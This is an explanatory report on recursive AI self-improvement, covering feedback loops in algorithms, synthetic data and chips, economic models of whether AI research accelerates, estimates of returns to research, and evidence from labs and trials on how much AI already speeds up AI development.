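# How AI could speed up its own progress through algorithms, chip design and synthetic data, and whether this would favour the leading countries

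## What are the feedback loops, and what do they feed?

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) helps to develop better AI, which can then help more effectively with the next round. Developers already use AI systems to write and test the code that trains new systems, chip designers use them to improve circuits, and language models produce text and exercises from which later models learn. Each of these is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. Researchers disagree about how strong the loops are. If they are strong, AI capabilities could grow faster and faster, and the leading countries, mainly the United States, might pull further ahead of those behind, mainly China. The gap might hardly change if the loops are weak or their benefits spread easily.

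### Compute, algorithms and data

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model works through examples, and a procedure measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. The result depends on three inputs. Compute, short for computation, is the arithmetic that chips carry out. Algorithms are the methods for structuring, training and running the model. Data are the texts, images, problems and solutions the model learns from.

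Progress in methods is harder to measure than progress in chips. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same level with a third of the compute triples algorithmic efficiency. By the paper's figures, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. That figure covers only how well a model predicts text and leaves out practical abilities.

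Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with three times the chips and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute, because matching its results with the old methods would take nine times the original number of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates the yearly growth of effective compute from three factors. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. The report acknowledges that each factor is uncertain and also cites an estimate of 6 for algorithmic efficiency, which would double the total.

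The feedback loops can act on these factors. AI that finds better training methods raises the third factor, AI that designs better chips raises the first, and AI that builds chip factories increases the number of chips that money can buy. Data are not among the factors, because effective compute measures how much training a developer can do. A developer with plenty of it may still lack good material to train on.

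Effective compute also differs from capability. If each step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute each year yields one step a year, which is steady progress. Capability would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome, or anything between them, possible.

### Four loops and their delays

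In the **algorithm loop**, AI improves the methods developers use to train and run AI, and the more capable AI that results looks for the next improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists where AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already do such work, from machine-learning engineering to the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. The paper notes that an agent may make a model cheaper to train without making the research process itself more efficient. The loop closes only when the gain leads to better research. The delay in this loop is short. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can take days.

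In the **data loop**, models write, rewrite or select training data, and the next training run produces better models. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, while its underlying design stayed fixed. A language model can use a great deal of computation on a hard problem, and its developers can then train a successor to produce the good answers more directly. The delay is again weeks to months, since new data do not affect a model until it is trained on them.

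Forethought counts such synthetic data as part of software, along with algorithms, which is reasonable because the two have similar delays. Genewein and colleagues separate them, comparing changes in a system's design to genetic evolution and the build-up of reusable data to cultural evolution. The separation also has practical grounds. Developers can check an algorithmic gain by measuring the compute it saves, whereas generated data help only if a person or an automatic test can sort good examples from bad. The two also spread differently, because a rival can collect a model's answers without learning how its makers trained it.

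In the **chip-design loop**, AI helps to design chips that perform more operations per second or per unit of energy, developers use those chips to train better AI, and that AI helps to design the next chips. Forethought defines this loop broadly, to include research at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. A factory can often start printing a new design without refitting, but a new manufacturing technique has to be added to the production line first. In either case, a better chip makes little difference until factories have produced it in large numbers, which Forethought says takes "many months". With the design work included, a year or more seems a reasonable estimate.

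The **chip-production loop** is the slowest. In it, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories, which provide compute for more and better AI. The full loop includes mining, transport, construction and running the plants. A new factory takes years to build. Robotics has also advanced more slowly than most of AI, which is one reason Forethought expects automation to reach this loop last.

AI might shorten all of these delays, but some waiting is hard to remove. As Genewein and colleagues point out, even an AI that does research at superhuman speed has to run experiments and wait for the results. There is also a limit to how fast manufacturing can go.

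### Assisting, replacing and surpassing researchers

How much a feedback loop can do depends on how good the AI in it is. The most widely used terms for describing this come from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper replaces that single threshold with five levels of performance and rates breadth separately, so a system can score very high on one task and low in general.

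| Level | Performance | Example with a single narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, IBM's question-answering system |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer |
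| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

A competent AGI must reach the second level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but need not do physical work. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues, who also use "competent" as their bar for AGI, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Their examples from 2026 include a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

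Morris and colleagues rate AI's autonomy on a separate scale from its ability. On this scale, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or a fully autonomous agent. A laboratory may have a system capable of full autonomy and still choose to use it as a tool. Three relations between AI and human researchers matter most for the feedback loops.

AI that *assists* researchers takes over some stages of their work, and the stages people still do limit the pace. If programming takes up 40 per cent of a project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still needs 60 per cent of the original time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that saving effort in one stage need not shorten the whole development cycle.

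AI that can *replace* researchers makes improvements at least as good as theirs, autonomously and at the same cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this condition "R&D automatability", but note that regulation or slow adoption could still keep people in the jobs. AI that *surpasses* researchers achieves what no human team could, or does so far sooner. This category includes artificial superintelligence, the "ASI" in the title of the DeepMind report. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

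The general levels are a rather coarse way to judge a loop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching a few specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research, because abilities arrive unevenly and a system could matter to national security while still being unable to fold clothes. Measurement is also a problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of adults across ten mental faculties, and finds large gaps in the existing tests for several of them, including learning. The algorithm loop depends on how well a system does AI research, and a system could excel at that well before it qualified as a competent AGI, or could qualify and be mediocre at it.

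### From Good's argument to Forethought's loops

The idea predates the technology. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that machines, once they began to think, would soon overtake human ability. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described how this might happen. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with a baby's, and then, for a little more money, one with the baby Newton's. People would educate this last machine, explain to it how it was built, and set it to work on "a far more economical and larger machine". Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before. His description of the new machine fits the modern arithmetic strikingly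 well, with "economical" standing for efficiency and "larger" for hardware.

The most widely quoted version came three years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

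The premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They establish that the machine can design a better one, but not that the better one will find the next step as easy. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the series may slow down. In 1962 Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

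Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the question in terms of returns, meaning how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. Depending on the answer, the process fizzles out, grows steadily like the world economy, or explodes. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the arithmetic shows why the delays in the four loops matter, since two loops with equal returns can run at very different speeds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a similar model, in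 which self-amplifying improvement begins when the system crosses a stability boundary, not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence.

Good described a single process in which one machine designs the next. In 2025, Forethought divided that process by asking which parts of AI development a machine could take over, in what order and with what delay. It identified separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. On this account, one loop could be too weak to sustain rapid progress by itself, while several together could be strong enough.

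### Loop, acceleration and explosion

Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement comes from conflating three increasingly strong claims: that a feedback loop exists, that it makes progress accelerate, and that it leads to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues observe that nearly every technology is part of some feedback loop, so the existence of one is weak evidence about the future pace of progress.

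Suppose effective compute doubles every twelve months, and then AI begins to help. The next doubling takes nine months, but the easy improvements run out and later doublings take ten months, then twelve, then fifteen. The feedback loop brings the gains forward, but its effect fades.

Now suppose instead that the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so successive doublings take twelve months, six, four, three, and so on. Growth keeps getting faster, but the total time the doublings take has no upper limit, so effective compute remains finite at every date and there is no explosion in the strict sense.

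If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then one and a half), infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean this kind of growth, which tends to infinity in finite time. No physical process can reach infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape well before that point. Forethought uses the term more loosely, for AI progress that becomes very fast because of a feedback loop. Two authors can therefore expect much the same course of events but disagree about whether an explosion is likely.

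AI has advanced quickly in part because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people, and acceleration that comes from these added inputs is not evidence of a strong feedback loop. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while such outside inputs stay fixed. This requires each gain to contribute strongly enough to the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged from rough figures that AI did not yet meet this condition but was moving closer.

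### Leaders and followers

In 1962, Good supposed that if the first two machines were in America and Russia, they would confer by satellite and decide to merge, which might lead to world government. Later writers have been less hopeful. Morris and colleagues warn that the first nation to achieve superintelligence may gain a substantial geopolitical and military advantage.

However strong a feedback loop is, it favours the leader only if its gains stay with the leader, at least until the next gain arrives. Suppose a leader has ten units of effective compute and a follower has five. If the leader's AI discovers a training method that doubles efficiency, the leader has twenty units to the follower's five. But if the method then appears in a published paper, or an engineer takes it to a new employer, the follower rises to ten and the ratio returns to two to one. How long gains stay with the leader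 probably differs between loops, since a training method, unlike a chip factory, can be sent abroad in a file.

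## When does a feedback loop speed progress up, and when does it fade?

The value of a lead in one of these loops depends on how much each gain helps with the next. Economists have a standard way to work this out, which they developed for research done by people and have since applied to AI.

### Jones's equation for research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises productivity. It helped to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, it reads:

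growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort (such as the number of researchers) and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, once efficiency has doubled, the same team makes it grow half as fast. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

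Whenever β is above zero, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort. The same researchers could speed up progress without help only if ideas got easier to find.

### Letting AI join the research

The algorithm loop adds a second route from efficiency back to research, which runs through more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe both routes with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Progress accelerates by itself if

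direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

The *direct effect* is the percentage change in how much improvement the same researchers make in a month when efficiency rises by one per cent, leaving aside any help from better AI. In Jones's equation it equals 1 − β, so it is below one if ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency's effect on capability* is the percentage by which a model improves when its training becomes one per cent more efficient. *Capability's effect on research* is the percentage by which monthly improvement rises when the AI helping the researchers becomes one per cent more capable. The last two are multiplied because greater efficiency makes the AI more capable, which in turn speeds up research.

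The threshold is one because the growth rate is monthly improvement divided by current efficiency. If both rise by one per cent, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency, the growth rate climbs, and if it rises by a smaller percentage, the growth rate falls.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, efficiency's effect on capability is 2 and capability's effect on research is 0.2. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and progress fades. If developers then learn to use AI better and capability's effect on research rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though ideas get harder to find as quickly as before.

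The condition may hold at one time and not at another, because elasticities can change and bottlenecks tend to lower them. For instance, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, however good the AI working on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts".

"Capability" here also means only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improves slowly at other work. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could then speed up without a similar speed-up in the wider economy.

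### When AI does all the research

The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works through this case. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on r, which equals λ ÷ β and is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once.

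If r = 0.5, doubling total research produces only half a doubling of efficiency. A full doubling therefore requires total research to quadruple, so each doubling needs four times as much work as the last. The AI workforce has only doubled in the meantime, so the work takes twice as long. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, with twice the workforce to do it. If parallel work is fully effective (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

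| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |

The whole endless series would take about 20 months if r stayed at 2 rather than falling as AI approached the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do.

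If parallel work is less effective, the slowdown and the speed-up are both milder, but the dividing line between them stays at r = 1. With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last at r = 0.5, instead of twice as long. At r = 2, it takes 84 per cent as long, instead of 71 per cent.

Progress that fades can still be fast for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from more and better chips.

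### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need records of a field's progress and of the effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software and for the US economy.

| Field | Measure of progress | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computing needed for a given playing strength, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
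| Computer vision | Computing needed for training, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | Amount of experience needed for training, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | Speed, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | Speed, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
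| US economy | Productivity, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how much stronger each version plays. They also publish the number of tests they run each day on proposed changes, which served as the measure of effort. The estimate of r is slightly below one, though its margin of error extends above one. The separate estimates of λ and β imply that, if AI took over such research, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take less than seven years and multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Growth with an r slightly below one would therefore be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth for quite some time.

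For the other four software fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate for progress and measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. The figure for SAT solvers is especially rough because it rests on another paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The US data did not even establish that the number of researchers affects productivity.

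Each of these fields is also an imperfect guide to how AI could speed up its own progress. The size of an AI workforce depends on how much computing power a finished system needs to run. The data on chess, SAT solvers and linear programming roughly measure this, but research in those fields is unlike modern AI research. Research in computer vision and reinforcement learning is more similar, but the data there measure the computing power needed for training. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess and does not consider the evidence strong enough to show that software alone could sustain an acceleration.

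Eth and Davidson arrive at a higher range. They start with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and raise it for two reasons. Techniques applied after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which they think could as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures leave out, might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and a loop that runs on software alone would not. The adjustments are largely judgement, and the final range includes both fading and strong acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) accordingly puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own at about 50 per cent, provided people do not slow it down.

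The correction for a fixed number of chips could be larger. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use figures for AI laboratories and assume that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input. More AI researchers would then increase only the remaining third, which would cut the effective r to about a third of its value, below one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

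The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. To judge the loop today, while people still do much of the work, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability.

The index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones solve almost everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced a way to link them, using the fact that many models have taken several of the same tests. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different papers. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

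1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of about 145. The expected score is 25 per cent for a model at 140 on the index and 72 per cent for one at 150. A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the test results, without using any information about release dates or training compute.

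The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Scores can shift when new results come in, and developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is.

Progress on the index has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Investment was also growing rapidly, so the acceleration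 is not necessarily self-sustaining.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent at most

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product:

return to research × capability's effect on research effort × efficiency's effect on capability > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. One way to estimate it is to divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments, so the return is about 1.

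The estimate of how efficiency affects capability comes from comparing models' index scores with their training compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds about 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

With these two values, progress speeds up only if capability's effect on research effort exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional index point must raise the combined research effort of people and AI by more than about 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last.

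Recent growth in research effort falls short of this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At the time of the earlier release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow roughly tenfold.

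Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour made up a third of that effort and compute the rest, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise the total by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return, which is hard to estimate. Dividing one growth rate by another gives the correct return only when both rates have been steady for a long time. For Stockfish, this method gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. If the true return in AI were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31 per cent a point, far above the recent record. If it were 2, the top of Forethought's range, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, slightly below the 9 per cent upper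 bound. One estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. Combined with a tripling of research effort, that would imply a return of about 2. The conclusion that AI has not yet crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on the belief that the survey figure is inflated.

Changes to the index also affect the productivity gain required. The paper illustrates its threshold with Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which it places one point apart. To meet the threshold, the newer model would have to make research 15 per cent more productive. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.8* now gives the model a score of 160, three points above Anthropic's April 2026 model. A three-point gap would require a gain of more than 50 per cent.

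### The weakest number, and why it may be rising

The input with the weakest evidence is the effect of AI capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, because studies of AI's usefulness rarely report how much productivity changes with each step in capability. They would like a randomised trial in which some researchers use a more capable model than others.

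Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an indirect estimate, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a factor for how much an index point is worth in extra copies of a model. Earlier work puts this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would barely be enough. They found no data on the actual share, which they think is still low, and they consider the estimates of the factor out of date.

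They still expect capability to have a growing effect on research. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. An average over 16 points can hide this change, so the most recent points may be worth more than 9 per cent even if the earliest were worth almost nothing.

A more capable model also has a larger effect on total research effort when a larger share of research compute is used to run models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the extra computing is also an input to research, and the calibration omits its growth. If research effort is now more than tripling each year while algorithmic efficiency still only triples, the return to research has fallen below one and the threshold has risen.

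## How much does AI already speed up the search for better algorithms?

The least certain number in the calculation above is the effect of AI on research effort, which depends on what AI does in a laboratory from day to day. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies, and each measures it differently. There are few independent trials, and most are out of date.

### One cycle of research

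Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training began with short texts and moved on to long ones. The researcher turns this idea into a specific proposal, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and interprets the results. If they look good, the team tests the change at larger and larger scales. Most ideas fail at some point in this process, but a change that keeps working goes into the next full training run.

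People still choose most of the ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Google reports its staff use AI for this "to different degrees depending on the task". An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people usually have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

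By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the results.

AI is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup is not a forecast for real training runs, because it depends heavily on how much the starting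 code can be improved.

For *analysis*, the evidence is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher was about to make a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A judging model that could see how the session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time. AI can therefore catch some of a researcher's mistakes, but the test doesn't show that it has better judgement overall.

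*Scaling up* takes the longest because a full training run lasts months. AI helps here mostly by finding faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced it to one obscure setting in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Yet Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

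In April 2026 Anthropic published an example of AI agents running nearly the whole cycle. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from zero, for doing only as well as the weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, for doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

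Staff now give AI larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI does less well on tasks without a clear score. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate this work.

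### The measured pace of algorithmic progress

If AI has made this research much faster, algorithmic efficiency should be rising faster than it used to. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from additional compute alone and credit the rest of the improvement to better methods. For example, if a model from 2022 predicts text as well as a model from 2020 that used nine times the compute, methods became nine times as efficient in two years, or three times as efficient each year. Real models rarely match this exactly, so researchers fill the gaps with a statistical formula that relates compute to performance.

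The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Using more than 200 test results for models released between 2012 and 2023, they found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The estimate covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list it alongside several later estimates.

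| What the estimate covers | Year of estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2024 | 3 times |
| Pretraining of small models | 2025 | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining at the scale of leading models | 2025 | 2.5 times |
| The whole process, including later training | 2025 | 3.5 times |
| The whole process, including later training | 2026 | 10 times |

The gains for small and leading models differ because some methods help only when a developer has a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If algorithm quality is 100 and compute is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling algorithm quality changes nothing, but doubling compute raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400. The real effect is presumably much milder, but part of what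 the standard method counts as better algorithms may still depend on the growth in chips. If so, AI searching for better algorithms on a fixed number of chips would gain less than past progress suggests.

The tenfold estimate includes kinds of improvement that the threefold estimate leaves out, so the difference between them does not show that AI has tripled the pace. Even the two estimates for the whole process use different methods. To detect a speed-up, researchers would need to apply one method to the years before and after AI began to help. But they lack reliable figures for the compute used to train models since 2024, so evidence of a speed-up has to come from the people developing the algorithms.

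### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether AI makes people faster, and the best-known one found that it made them slower. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and could use AI only on a randomly chosen set of those tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

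The models in that trial, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they wanted its help with. AI reduced the time a task took by an estimated 18 per cent among people from the first trial and 4 per cent among new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because AI was likely to have helped most with the tasks that were held back.

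The first trial is still useful as a check on surveys, which supply most of the later evidence. Its programmers believed they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. They were asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower". If both groups overestimated by a factor of 1.5, METR's range would fall to between 0.9 and 1.3 times, and Anthropic's figure to 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error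 with different people and much better models, but its size could determine whether the typical technical worker has gained a lot or hardly anything.

Anthropic's staff may well gain more from AI than most people, because they had a model that the public did not and know better than almost anyone how to use it. They also work for the company that sells it. The poll compares working with AI to working without it, so it does not measure how much faster the research went in 2026 than in 2025, when staff already had coding agents.

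The amount of code is a weaker measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day into the company's codebase as in 2024, after four years in which the number hardly changed. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Some of the lines also come from work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

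OpenAI's hundredfold figure is the increase in the share of its research compute used to run coding models inside the company. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have been below 1 per cent six months earlier. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the models useful enough to justify a good deal of compute they could have used for experiments, but it does not measure how much research they got in return.

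### Why a faster coder is not an equally faster laboratory

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The table shows the result when AI makes coding four times as fast or instantaneous.

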